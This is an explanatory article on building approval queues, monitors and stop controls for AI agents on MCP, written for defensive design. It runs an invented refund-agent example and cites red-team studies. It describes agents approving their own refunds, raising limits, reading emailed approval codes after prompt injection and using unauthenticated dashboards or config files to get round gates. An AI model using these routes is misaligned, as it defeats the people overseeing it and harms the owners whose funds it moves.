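# Keeping AI agents from operating the monitors, approval queues and stop controls placed over them

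## Agents, tools and the controls placed over them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a mailbox, editing a file or paying a refund. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that work for a user "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". Some of these actions cost money or can't be undone, so the companies that run agents place controls over them. A monitor watches what the agent does, an approval queue holds risky actions until someone decides on them, and a stop control halts the agent. Builders now offer such controls as services that software calls much as an agent calls its tools. An agent that can reach one of these services through its own connections may be able to approve its own request or restart itself after a stop.

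### How text becomes an action

A language model only produces text. The application that runs it, called the host, lists the available functions in the model's input, with the name, description and expected arguments of each. When the model's output contains a structured request to run one of these functions, known as a tool call, the host passes it to the software that implements the function. That software runs the function with whatever credentials it holds and returns a result. The host adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes more text, which may include another tool call.

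Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to find mentions of an event in recent email, get a summary and save it to a file. The agent does this by chaining an email search, some retrievals and a write to disk. Granados (2026) points out in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that without tools, the model can only suggest the steps, and the user has to carry them out.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common format for messages between agents and tools. The owner of a mailbox or payment system makes it available through an MCP server. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) architecture, one host can run many clients, each connected to a server. A tool call is a small message, such as the sample on the official Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that asks a server to run a tool named `search` with the query `otters`. The sample also includes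 the name of the application that sent it, but has no field for whether a person or a model chose the call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself. It recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a call.

The model produces text, which can affect the world only through ordinary software. That software can block a tool call instead of passing it on or carrying it out, so a control that prevents harm has to be placed there.

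### What each control does

A monitor reads the agent's tool calls and their results, and sometimes the model's written reasoning, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. It can be a set of fixed rules, a second model or a person with a dashboard. A monitor doesn't block actions itself, so its usefulness depends on an alert reaching someone who can act in time.

An action in an approval queue can't run until it is approved. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that can permit, deny or defer a call. When the gate defers a call, it saves a snapshot of the request and forwards nothing. The agent sees only that the call is pending. If no trusted decision arrives, the request expires and counts as denied.

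A stop control halts the agent or takes away its power to act, for instance by ending its process or revoking its credentials. Most stopped agents eventually resume work, so a stop control nearly always comes with a way to undo the stop. A release lets a stopped agent start again or a held action proceed, and most of the danger comes from releases.

Monitors, approval queues and stop controls need somebody to approve requests, adjust thresholds, silence false alarms and restart the agent. Control functions are the callable functions that do these jobs. It is hard to deny the agent access to them while keeping them convenient for everyone else.

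### Why builders put the controls on MCP

An approval queue could just as well be a web page with its own login, but builders have practical reasons to prefer MCP. One integration works with all of the many hosts that support the protocol. Anthropic reported in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that the protocol's development kits were downloaded more than 400 million times a month and that Claude's connector directory had more than 950 servers. MCP also makes login simpler, because an administrator authorises a server once through the company's identity system and staff in the right groups have it from their first login.

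Operators who spend the day in a chat assistant can ask it what is waiting and clear the queue without opening another tab. An extension called MCP Apps lets a server display buttons and forms inside the conversation. A company may also want one agent to supervise another, and the supervising agent then needs functions it can call.

Anthropic was describing connectors in general, but oversight services get the same conveniences, and connecting them also puts the control within easier reach of the agent. A login that covers a whole group becomes a risk once an agent runs under a member's account. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) explain in their post on the release candidate that a click on a button in a connector's interface travels over the same base protocol, and through the same audit and consent path, as a direct tool call. That works well for a search tool, but it means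 that a person's click on an "approve" button and a model's tool call can look the same to the server unless the builder adds something to distinguish them.

### An invented example: the refund agent

From here on, the running example is an invented online shop that uses an agent to answer complaints. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up orders and can call `issue_refund`. Refunds up to $500 go through at once, and anything larger must wait in a queue for a member of staff. The shop runs the queue, the alerts and the stop control as one oversight service on MCP, with seven functions.

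| Function | What staff use it for | What it does if the agent calls it |
|---|---|---|
| `list_pending` | See which refunds are waiting | Shows the agent the item numbers that `approve` takes |
| `approve` | Pay a held refund | Pays the agent's own request |
| `deny` | Refuse a held refund | Removes a request before a person has seen it |
| `set_limit` | Change the $500 threshold | Raises the threshold so that nothing queues |
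| `mute_alert` | Silence a false alarm | Silences a real one |
| `stop` | Halt the agent | Does little harm, unless it also accepts the names of other agents |
| `resume` | Restart a stopped agent | Cancels the stop |

Suppose a developer connects the oversight service to the same host as the agent, and all seven functions land in the agent's tool list.

1. The agent calls `issue_refund` for $740. The service holds the request as item 31 and answers "pending".
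2. The model's input now contains an unfinished task and a function whose description reads "release a pending refund". The model writes a call to `approve` for item 31.
3. The service checks that item 31 exists and that the caller has logged in. Both are true, so it pays the $740.

Every component worked as its programmer intended, and the log contains an approved refund. This is self-approval, and an auditor who assumed that only staff could call `approve` would see nothing odd in the log.

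`set_limit` may be a worse function to leave exposed than `approve`, which attracts the most attention, because a single call changes how every later refund is treated and leaves no approvals to inspect. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the general problem. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could get at a file, one must check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. A reviewer who checks only whether the refund agent can pay $740 directly has made only the first of these checks.

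Deleting the seven names from the agent's tool list is only a partial fix. Millstone and colleagues point out that if a hidden tool can still be called, the path that runs it also needs a check.

### Error, injection and a task pursued too far

The model could have called `approve` in step 2 for different reasons. It may have made a mistake, such as treating "pending" as a task to finish. It may have followed a prompt injection, which is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Here, that could be a line in the customer's email stating that the refund already has clearance and only needs releasing. Or, with no attacker involved and the $500 rule clearly stated in its input, the model may have called `approve` anyway because the customer had waited four days and the task was to resolve the complaint.

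The cause matters to anyone who investigates afterwards. A mistake suggests rewriting the function's description, an injection suggests looking into the sender, and an agent that pursued its task past a known limit raises questions about its instructions or training. But the oversight service receives the same function name, item number and login in all three cases.

Asking the model to sort good instructions from bad ones does not solve prompt injection. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents are useful partly because they follow new instructions they find while working, such as a tool's documentation, which is meant to change their behaviour. Whether a change counts as an injection depends on where the text came from and how far it alters the task, and current agents have poor information about where text came from.

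Millstone and colleagues therefore treat the agent as untrusted "whether because of an attack, model failure, or ordinary task pursuit", and do not claim to be able to tell these causes apart. They put the check in a proxy outside the model and tested it in 3,621 trials, using four models and mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two workplace ticketing systems. In the main comparison, protected data leaked or a forbidden action completed in 57.6% of trials with agents guided only by prompts, and in 0.2% with the proxy. Agents with the proxy also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% against 79.1%. The evaluation did not cover lasting human approval, so the result supports placing the check outside the model but does not show how well any particular approval queue works.

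### Four older ideas

Security engineers were containing programs they could not trust long before language models, and four of their ideas fit the refund agent closely.

The oldest of these controls is the reference monitor. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. His panel assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account, and proposed a mechanism that checks a list of what each program may do whenever that program tries to use data, a device or another program. The panel's sample list includes "stop" as a privilege, alongside "read" and "write". The mechanism must be tamperproof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Any program exempted from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and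 has to meet the same standard. Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell operating system that ran mostly with memory checks off and, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too big to verify.

An instruction in the refund agent's prompt never to call `approve` fails as a control because text in an email may override it, nothing forces the model to apply it, and nobody can test a language model completely. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a monitor refuses correctly 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%.

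*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler could write to its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it using a permission the user did not have. The compiler "serves two masters", as Hardy put it, and had no way to show which one's authority it was using for a given write.

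The obvious patches fail because a check for the billing file's name misses the other sensitive files, and a ban on the whole directory blocks legitimate uses. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output only with a token from the user who asked for it. Hardy's diagnosis, which matters even more for agents, was that the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission. The refund agent was likewise safe enough until a developer connected it to the oversight service, after which a customer who could never log in to that service could reach it by writing an email.

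Privilege separation deals with the extra permission by splitting the program. It grew out of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program should run with only the powers its job needs. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applied privilege separation to OpenSSH, the widely used remote-login software. One process handles all the network traffic and holds no special powers. A second, privileged process accepts only a short list of requests from the first and shuts down if it receives an invalid one. The list changes as the login proceeds. The first process can request a signature but can never obtain the signing key.

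About two thirds of OpenSSH's code ran without privileges after the split, and login times barely changed. The split would have limited the damage from several serious flaws in earlier versions. One of these was in an outside compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have caught it. Provos and colleagues also warn that attackers will next target the list of permitted requests. For the refund agent, that list should include "ask for a refund" but not "approve".

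Saltzer and Schroeder use a confusingly similar name, separation of privilege, for a different principle: a lock should need two keys, held by different parties, so that no single accident or deception opens it. This is closer to separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes a sensitive action may not also approve it. David Clark and David Wilson brought that rule from commercial practice into the theory of computer security in 1987. The rule depends on the two parties not failing together. A second agent that reads the same customer email before approving a refund is a weak check, because one sentence injected into the email may manipulate both agents.

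*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency NIST's catalogue of safeguards for federal systems, includes the rule as control AC-5. Under AC-5, organisations should divide duties so that abuse requires collusion, and keep the people who administer access away from the audit functions. That is a reason not to give one account both `set_limit` and `mute_alert`. Control AC-6 extends least privilege to processes acting on behalf of users, a description that fits an agent. One of its enhancements bars unauthorised users from privileged functions, which NIST says include disabling, circumventing or altering a security control. On that reading, `approve`, `set_limit`, `mute_alert` and `resume` are all privileged functions, and the refund agent should hold none of them.

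## What the Model Context Protocol enforces and what it leaves to the builder

To take `approve` away from the refund agent, a builder has to identify where software can refuse the call and which component must refuse it. The 28 July 2026 revision of MCP uses MUST for requirements, SHOULD for recommendations that a developer may depart from with good reason, and MAY for options. Which component a rule binds matters as much as how strict the rule is. The oversight service can't verify whether a host follows the rules, so a MUST that binds only the host doesn't protect the service from a host that is badly built or controlled by an attacker.

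An `approve` call has six steps. The host discovers the function, the model chooses it, the host may ask a person for consent, the request is sent with an access token, the service checks the request, and the service pays.

### From the tool list to the consent prompt

The agent learns that `approve` exists when its host asks the oversight service for a list of tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server MAY fit this list to the caller's permissions, so the shop could show staff all seven functions and the agent none. The protocol doesn't require this, and a simple server gives every caller the same list. A shop that does vary the list has to watch the `cacheScope` field, described in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). This field, new in the 2026 revision, controls whether shared intermediaries may keep a copy of the list. If the service marks the staff list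 "public", a proxy could give its copy to the agent.

The protocol doesn't restrict which tool the model chooses. The server can attach annotations, which are optional descriptions of how a tool behaves, such as a hint that it only reads data. Clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a malicious server could label any tool harmless. The shop trusts its own service, so its host could use an annotation on `approve` to decide when to ask for consent, but the annotation can't block a call. Each annotation also describes only one tool, while a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog argues that risk depends on the whole session, because users combine tools from several servers. The developer did this by connecting the oversight service to the refund agent.

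The protocol only recommends that hosts ask for consent. Clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the arguments first, but a host that never asks can still conform. Since June 2026, OpenAI has let ChatGPT users choose whether connected apps ask always, before making changes, or only before important changes. Business administrators control the defaults.

Even a host that always prompts for confirmation may help little here. The argument to `approve` is an item number, so the prompt could show "31" but not $740. If the refund agent answers email overnight, nobody is there to see the prompt.

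### The access token

Checking an access token, a string that a client presents in place of a password, is the first step that doesn't depend on the host working correctly. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation OPTIONAL. Servers that support it over HTTP SHOULD follow a scheme based on OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account. Servers that use stdio, which means they run as a local process and exchange text directly with the host, SHOULD NOT follow this scheme and should instead take credentials from their environment.

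The stdio transport is a poor fit for an oversight service. Every call comes through the host that started the service, so the service has no separate tokens for staff and the agent. An approval queue should run over HTTP with authorisation switched on.

When MCP authorization is on, the client MUST send a token with every HTTP request, and the server MUST check the token's audience, which is the service the token was issued for. The oversight service will therefore reject a token for the shop's order-lookup server. But a token with the right audience may still belong to the agent, and the audience check doesn't distinguish calls to `list_pending` from calls to `approve`.

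Scopes, which are named permissions attached to a token, can make that distinction. The shop could define `refunds:approve` and reserve it for staff. The protocol doesn't require such a scope, so a service may use one scope for everything. Servers MUST recognise that a broad scope can include narrower ones, so an agent with an `admin` scope may pass the check for `refunds:approve`.

A missing scope doesn't necessarily end the matter either:

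1. The agent calls `approve` without the scope. The service SHOULD refuse with status 403 and name the scope that is missing.
2. A client acting for a user SHOULD then request a wider token, which combines the old scopes with the new one. A client acting on its own behalf MAY do so or give up.
3. If the authorisation server, which issues the tokens, grants the request, the client retries the call.

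Letting an agent request more permissions as it works is convenient for ordinary tools but risky for approvals. In a shop, for example, a supervisor who clicks through an unexpected permission screen could let the agent approve the current refund and every later one while the token lasts. The agent might get that scope at its first login, because clients SHOULD request every scope on the server's published list when the server's first challenge names none. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing every scope and using catch-all scopes such as `full-access` as common mistakes.

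The shop should therefore configure the authorisation server never to issue `refunds:approve` to the agent's client, no matter who clicks to authorise it. The protocol leaves that policy to the builder. Recognising the client by its published identity document isn't enough on a shared machine, because the document proves control of a web domain but doesn't identify the local program receiving the login.

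### Forwarded tokens and borrowed consent

The oversight service also has to call the payment company, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a separate token for that call. Forwarding the token the service received from its caller would be token passthrough, which the protocol bans. Servers MUST NOT accept tokens meant for another service or pass on the ones they receive.

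The ban on token passthrough matters for an approval queue because an agent holding a token that the payment company accepts could issue a refund directly, bypassing the queue and the $500 limit. With passthrough, the payment company's log may also show the wrong party behind a request. The service should keep its payment credential where the agent can't read it.

MCP also has a version of Hardy's confused deputy problem. A proxy server connects many MCP clients to another company's system and may use one fixed identity there for all of them. That system can then record a user's consent to the proxy and skip the prompt for it next time, which gives a new client access the user never granted it.

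The remedy is to ask the user's consent for each client separately. Before forwarding a user to the other company, the proxy MUST check its own record of which clients that user has approved. Its consent page MUST name the client, list the permissions and show where the tokens will go. In the shop, a supervisor's consent for the staff console would then not carry over to the agent's host. But if the supervisor approves the agent's host too, per-client consent gives the proxy no way to tell the supervisor's clicks there from calls the model writes.

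### What the service checks before it pays

Under the Model Context Protocol, servers MUST validate inputs, limit the rate of calls and "implement proper access controls". The last rule is mandatory, but it leaves the builder to decide what counts as proper. The protocol's security guidance lists relying on token scopes alone, with no authorisation logic in the server, as a common mistake.

The 2026 revision removed protocol sessions, so builders can't rely on a session to show that later calls come from the staff member who logged in at the start. A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the client an identifier, called a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument. Servers MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as authentication. They SHOULD make handles hard to guess and tie them to the user named in the verified token.

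A handle such as "item 31" is a poor choice because anyone who has seen it can guess that the next one is "item 32". In its guidance on tool servers, the Agentic AI Foundation notes that the model can see handles and pass them around, and advises checking on every call that the caller owns what the handle refers to.

That ownership check is wrong for an approval queue. It works for a shopping cart, which should open only for the user who created it. But the refund agent created item 31, so the same check would let the agent approve its own item. `approve` must instead refuse the creator and anything else acting under the creator's account. MCP has no such rule, so the builder has to write this separation of duties into the service.

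A refusal also needs careful wording. Clients SHOULD pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct its call and try again, which helps when a date is in the wrong format. But if an error from the `approve` tool explains which condition failed, the agent may look for a way to meet that condition. "A member of staff will decide" is a better reply.

A customer could be paid twice if the connection breaks before the answer arrives. The client MUST then send the request again under a new request number, even though the first request may already have gone through. The software company TinyFish quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect, "is not directly enforced by MCP". The service needs its own record that item 31 is paid, because it can't recognise a duplicate by its request number.

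### Asking a person in the middle of a call

The shop could drop `approve` and have the service request a decision during `issue_refund`. This would use MCP's elicitation feature, in which a server requests input from the user through the client. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes. In form mode, the host displays a form and sends back the answer. In URL mode, the host offers a link to a web page, and what the user enters there goes to the service without passing through the host.

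Servers MUST NOT use form mode to request passwords, keys, access tokens or payment credentials, and MUST use URL mode instead. The protocol's definition of sensitive information covers "secrets and credentials that grant access or authorize transactions". A yes or no answer to "Pay $740?" is neither a secret nor a credential, so on a literal reading, asking for this approval in form mode complies with the protocol.

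An `accept` reply to a service's request is weak evidence that a person approved anything, because the host writes the message. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, part of the documentation for the official Ruby development kit, describes a client that answers these requests automatically once a developer has registered a handler. A handler is ordinary code, and the service can't distinguish one that asks a person from one that always accepts. Hosts that support default values SHOULD also pre-fill them, so a person can approve a form that defaults to "yes" just by pressing Enter.

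URL mode lets the service put the question on its own page, behind its own login. Several rules protect the page:

- The client MUST show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it.
- It MUST NOT fetch the page in advance, and MUST open it in a way that keeps the client and the model from reading it.
- The server MUST verify who opened the link, and MUST NOT build a login into the link itself.

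In URL mode, `accept` means only that the user agreed to open the page. The service has to check its own records to see whether the user then approved the refund. If the builder has the service issue the refund on `accept` alone, the approval has the same weakness as in form mode.

Many hosts may not offer URL mode. Vercel, a web hosting company, writes in its guide to elicitation that the choice of mode in practice depends on what clients support. Servers MUST NOT send a request in a mode that the client hasn't declared. If the agent's host supports only forms, the service should leave the refund in the queue for staff instead of using a form.

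Elicitation also goes to the wrong person for some controls. The server MUST bind each request to the client and user it came from, which stops someone from passing their own link to a colleague who completes it by mistake. The person confirming is therefore the person whose agent made the request. That suits a customer buying something through an assistant, but a rule that a second member of staff must approve large refunds needs a separate approval route.

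### Calls that pause

Since the 2026 revision, a server can no longer initiate an elicitation request to the client. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), it ends the call with a result marked `input_required`, which contains its questions. The client gathers the answers and sends the original call again. The server can also include `requestState`, text that the client returns unchanged, so that the server needn't store anything between calls.

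The agent's host may therefore hold the only record of the paused request for the $740 refund. Servers MUST treat the returned text as attacker-controlled. If it affects authorisation, they MUST protect it against tampering, normally with a cryptographic seal, and reject any text that fails the check. They SHOULD include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request inside the seal, so that nobody can reuse the text for a different refund.

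A server can still receive the same sealed state twice. If the state must work only once, the server MUST enforce that itself. The Model Context Protocol project's official Python kit applies and verifies the seal, but builders still have to decide how to manage keys and handle repeats.

Staff may take hours to decide, and the Tasks extension handles such long waits. The server answers a call with a task number, and the client checks back until the task finishes. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* overview lists approval gates as a good use. The task's status changes to `input_required`, and the client sends the answer through the `tasks/update` method.

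The overview tells client developers to present such requests "to the user or model". Some are meant for a model, because a server may request text from the client's model. The extension's draft specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, adds that hosts MUST give a question inside a task the same trust as an ordinary elicitation. Like an approval given through a form, one sent through `tasks/update` therefore has the weakness that it comes from the agent's own host.

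A safer design leaves the task marked `working` while staff decide on the service's own page, and uses the task only to report the outcome. Builders also can't rely on `tasks/cancel` as a stop control, because the server has to acknowledge a cancellation but doesn't have to stop the work.

### Hiding `approve` behind a button

MCP Apps, the extension that puts buttons in the conversation, lets a builder hide a tool from the model while keeping it callable from a user interface. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) defines a `visibility` field that lists what can call a tool. By default, both the model and the interface can. If a builder sets an `approve` tool to "app" only, the host MUST leave it out of the agent's tool list, but a button from the same server can still call it.

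The setting that hides tools from the model began as a way to save space in the model's input. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* recommends it for refresh buttons, page controls and form submissions. The host is responsible for enforcing the setting, and in practice this often falls to the host's developer. The documentation for AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, has the developer split the list of tools and pass only the model-visible ones to the model. The host is also responsible for consent for actions from the interface, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* page for the Ruby kit.

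The visibility rules also leave two gaps. They require the host to reject an interface's call to a tool that isn't meant for it, but they don't require the host to reject a model's call to a hidden tool. Also, a host that doesn't support the extension treats the tool as a standard one, so `approve` could appear in the model's tool list. A server can check whether the client declares support for the extension before offering the tool, but this relies on the client's declaration being accurate.

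Hiding `approve` is still worthwhile because a model is less likely to call a function it has never seen. But the service should still refuse the call unless it includes proof that a person made the decision, in a form the agent's host couldn't have produced.

### The guarantees, feature by feature

The guarantees below assume that each component follows the rules that bind it.

| Protocol feature | What it guarantees about an `approve` call | What the builder must add |
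|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Nothing by default; the server MAY omit `approve` for some callers | A list without control functions for the agent, private caching, and a check on the call itself |
| Annotations | Nothing; they are hints | A rule that ignores hints when deciding who may approve |
| Consent prompt | Nothing; the prompt is a SHOULD | A decision the service can verify, showing the amount and the customer |
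| Authorisation | Nothing if switched off; otherwise a valid token on every HTTP request | HTTP with authorisation on, and separate identities for staff and agent |
| Audience check | The token is for this service | A check on which function the caller may use |
| Scopes | Nothing unless the service defines and checks them | A separate approval scope that the authorisation server never issues to the agent |
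| Passthrough ban | The service doesn't forward the caller's token | A payment credential out of the agent's reach |
| Consent for each client in proxies | One program doesn't inherit another's consent | A way to tell a person's click from a model's call in the same program |
| Handles | Knowing "item 31" doesn't count as a login | Refusal of the party that created the item |
| Form-mode elicitation | The host returned `accept` | Another route for any approval that matters |
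| URL-mode elicitation | The service verified who opened its page | A stored decision, no fallback to forms, and a separate route for a second approver |
| `requestState` | The server rejects altered state where it affects authorisation | Single use, expiry, and a record of what is already paid |
| Tasks extension | The same trust as ordinary elicitation | A decision made outside `tasks/update`, and a separate stop control |
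| MCP Apps visibility | A supporting host leaves `approve` out of the model's list | Refusal by the service when a call lacks proof of a person's decision |

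## Listing every route from the agent to a control

Before deciding what to close, a reviewer needs to list every function that changes oversight and every route the agent could take to it. For example, removing `approve` from a refund agent's tool list closes only one route to one function. Staff can probably also approve refunds from a web page, which the agent might be able to reach. Raising the approval limit to $1,000 would also let a $740 refund through without approval.

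### Starting from the controls

It's easier to work from the controls back to the agent than the other way round. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, a paper on human approvals that an agent can't take over, note how hard it is to evaluate all the ways an agent might combine its tools. An oversight service has a limited number of functions, and a reviewer can go through them one at a time:

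1. List every control function, including those that exist only in a staff console, a command line or a settings file.
2. Add the indirect ones, meaning anything that changes whether a decision is needed, who may make it or how long they have.
3. For each function, write down every place from which someone can use it and what that place asks for, such as a login, an emailed code or nothing.
4. List what the agent can read, write and call.
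5. Compare the two lists and mark each function as in reach, out of reach or unknown. Treat "unknown" as "in reach" until someone has checked.
6. Repeat the exercise whenever anyone gives the agent a new tool, credential or colleague.

Reviewers tend to miss the indirect functions because their names sound like routine administration. Editing a policy can exempt a class of refunds from the queue. Adding an approver creates a new account that can release refunds. If unanswered requests expire as denials, extending the timeout leaves more time for a careless approver to accept a bad one. Restoring last month's settings may bring back a limit that the shop has since lowered.

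The reviewer also has to ask who can add an approver, and then who can appoint the administrator who adds approvers, as with Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara. The reviewer can stop on reaching something the agent cannot use, such as a hardware key in the owner's pocket.

### What counts as reach

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, define an agent's reach as "the set of positions the agent controls". The set contains the agent's memory and context, every tool it can invoke, every output it reads and every surface it reads or writes, including its chat with the user. It also contains the machine the agent runs on and any credential stored there.

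Under this definition, a login code that the agent can read is in reach even if the agent can't alter it. The whole host machine is also in reach, whether or not the agent has a shell today. Breckenridge and colleagues make the same severe assumption about the host, though they concede that their own attacks succeeded without taking over the machine. They defend it by pointing to agents that have escaped their sandboxes through configuration mistakes. A reviewer can keep the assumption and still record host routes separately, since a function in the agent's tool list is the more urgent problem.

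Kodathala and colleagues hold that an approval protects an action only if someone who has compromised the agent still can't produce the approval, and only if it covers exactly the action that runs. They name several ways to fail the first half of that test:

| An approval is | if the agent can | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | See or reconstruct a valid response | The code arrives in an inbox the agent reads |
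| Forgeable | Compute a valid response without the person | The secret that generates the codes is stored on the agent's machine |
| Answerable | Write to the channel that carries the response | The person approves by typing "yes" in the agent's chat |
| Overlayable | Put its own words into the request as if they came from the service | The approver sees the agent's summary instead of the amount |

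In one red-team case, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the owner.

The type of login doesn't determine whether a control is independent of the agent. A passkey, a cryptographic key that replaces a password, normally counts as strong protection, but it gives no independence if it's stored on the agent's own machine.

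### Where the routes run

The simplest route is a direct tool call. To find such calls, the reviewer should request the tool list with the agent's own credentials, since the list can vary by caller.

Some tools are missing from the list an agent receives but still work when called. MCPlexer, a gateway between an AI application and its MCP servers, loads those servers' tools on demand by default. MCPlexer's *Architecture & Concepts* explains that the agent finds them through a search tool, so they don't appear in the initial list. MCPlexer's *Dashboard & Web UI* describes a default setting that puts them back in the list for OpenAI's Codex, which doesn't support on-demand loading. Two agents can therefore receive different lists from the same gateway. The reviewer should take the tool names from the server's code or configuration and try calling them.

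General tools are harder to assess because nobody considered oversight when installing them. A browser can open a staff console, a shell can run administrative commands, and a mailbox receives login codes and password resets. Breckenridge and colleagues tested coding agents under a rule that blocked the file-reading tool from opening a credentials file but left the shell available. For 7 of the 10 models, an agent published a secret from that file in at least one run.

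A shared credential lets the agent act as somebody else, because the service receives a valid login. The agent may run under a staff member's account, or a developer may have left an administrator's token where both the agent and a maintenance script can read it.

An agent may be able to get around a control by changing files instead of calling a function. If the service reads the $500 limit from a settings file, anything that can write to the file can change the limit. If the queue is a database on the same machine, a program with write access could mark item 31 as approved without calling `approve`, and a log that records only function calls would have no entry for the change.

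The last route goes through another agent or session. A supervising agent may legitimately hold `approve` and read text that the refund agent wrote. Agent Mesh's *Supervisor Protocol* argues for such supervisors because overnight work stalls while people sleep and, it estimates, about 80% of approvals are routine. It advises supervisors to judge requests by their structure, such as the file path, and offers a setting that hides the content to reduce the risk of injection. It also lets the caller fill in the name of whoever resolved the request, so a reviewer can't rely on that field to show who decided.

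### An emailed code in an open mailbox

Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, offers wallets from which an agent can spend up to a daily cap. Changing the cap requires a one-time code that Circle emails to the account owner. Breckenridge and colleagues gave agents a wallet with a $10 cap, access to the owner's mailbox and the task of summarising new mail, then exposed them to prompt injection. The researchers tested ten small and medium-sized models, all released between April and July 2026, and ran each one 50 times. The agents had instructions to act only on the user's message and never on anything a tool returned.

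With 7 of the 10 models, the gate failed at least once and the agent removed its own cap. The gate never failed with a Claude model. An early PYMNTS report, *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), gave the figure as nine of ten, but the paper's current version gives seven.

All ten models could reach the code, so their results differ because some follow injected text more readily than others. A model with no failures in fifty runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The researchers also used the same injected messages for every model, and expect that messages tailored to one model could succeed more often. An organization running a model that never failed in these tests should therefore still list the mailbox in its inventory.

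Breckenridge and colleagues told Circle about the problem on 22 September 2026, and Circle added a warning to its documentation telling users to enter the code themselves and never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email account. Anyone who can read the inbox can log in to the wallet and perform any operation, so the code protects much more than the cap. The researchers call the warning sensible but object that it leaves users to keep the inbox away from the agent. They recommend sending the approval through a device the agent can't operate. Users also have a reason to ignore the warning, because an assistant can't sort email without reading it.

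### MCPlexer and the rule against self-approval

MCPlexer's developers anticipated self-approval, which makes their product a good test of the inventory. An administrator can require approval for a group of tools, such as every GitHub tool that creates something. A call to one of those tools then waits up to 300 seconds by default for a decision, and the calling application must supply a justification. If nobody decides in time, the caller gets an error.

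MCPlexer's *Tool Approvals* gives reviewers a dashboard, web endpoints that other software can call, and three MCP tools that list, approve and deny pending calls. The MCP tools are designed to let a supervising agent work through the queue.

The safeguard is that "a session cannot approve its own tool call requests". The approver has to be a different session, the dashboard or a system process. This would have stopped the refund agent from approving item 31. It also produces records that name the requesting and approving sessions and show whether an agent, the dashboard or a system process made each decision. An auditor can use these records to find every approval that came through the MCP tools.

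But when MCPlexer runs as a background service, each client that connects gets its own session. Two sessions can belong to the same agent, or to two agents that have read the same injected email. The rule ensures that the approval came over a different connection from the request, but not that it came from a person or an independent agent.

The web endpoints are a more serious gap. According to MCPlexer's *REST API Reference*, the REST API has no authentication and trusts every request, and the dashboard has no login. The developers designed both for local use and warn against exposing them to untrusted networks without a proxy that checks who is calling. Following that advice keeps outsiders out, but a coding agent with a shell often runs on the same machine as the gateway. The session rule accepts approvals from the dashboard, and without a login MCPlexer has little basis for distinguishing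 a person at the dashboard from another local program.

An agent that can change the approval rules can get around the session rule's ban on self-approval. MCPlexer's web interface can edit or delete the approval rules, and so can a separate server described in MCPlexer's *MCP Control Server*, whose 19 tools manage the configuration and apply changes immediately. If an agent deletes the rule for a tool, its next call to that tool creates no approval request, so the ban doesn't apply. Write access to the database file in the user's home directory is another route, because that file holds the configuration, audit logs and credentials, as MCPlexer's *File Locations* shows.

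The control server has a read-only mode that would remove its part of the problem. Its own documentation page describes this mode as opt-in, but MCPlexer's *CLI Reference* lists it as the default. The pages also differ on whether the web interface has separate endpoints for approving and denying or one for both. None of the pages is dated, so a reviewer has to check the installed version, starting with the tools the control server offers.

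MCPlexer may still suit a developer who wants a pause before an assistant does something hasty. An agent with a shell on the same machine would have several routes around that pause.

### Where other products put the approve action

Permit.io and TrueFoundry both run gateways that hold MCP calls for a person to decide on in a web interface. With TrueFoundry, only administrators and people with an approver role can decide, and the agent receives a result that its call is pending. In Permit.io's *Require human approval for agent tool calls*, administrators decide in a dashboard. Permit.io also lets people approve changes by their own agents on a page linked from an email. Anyone who hasn't signed in recently, within 15 minutes by default, must sign in again or enter an emailed code. People with a passkey use it to confirm each decision.

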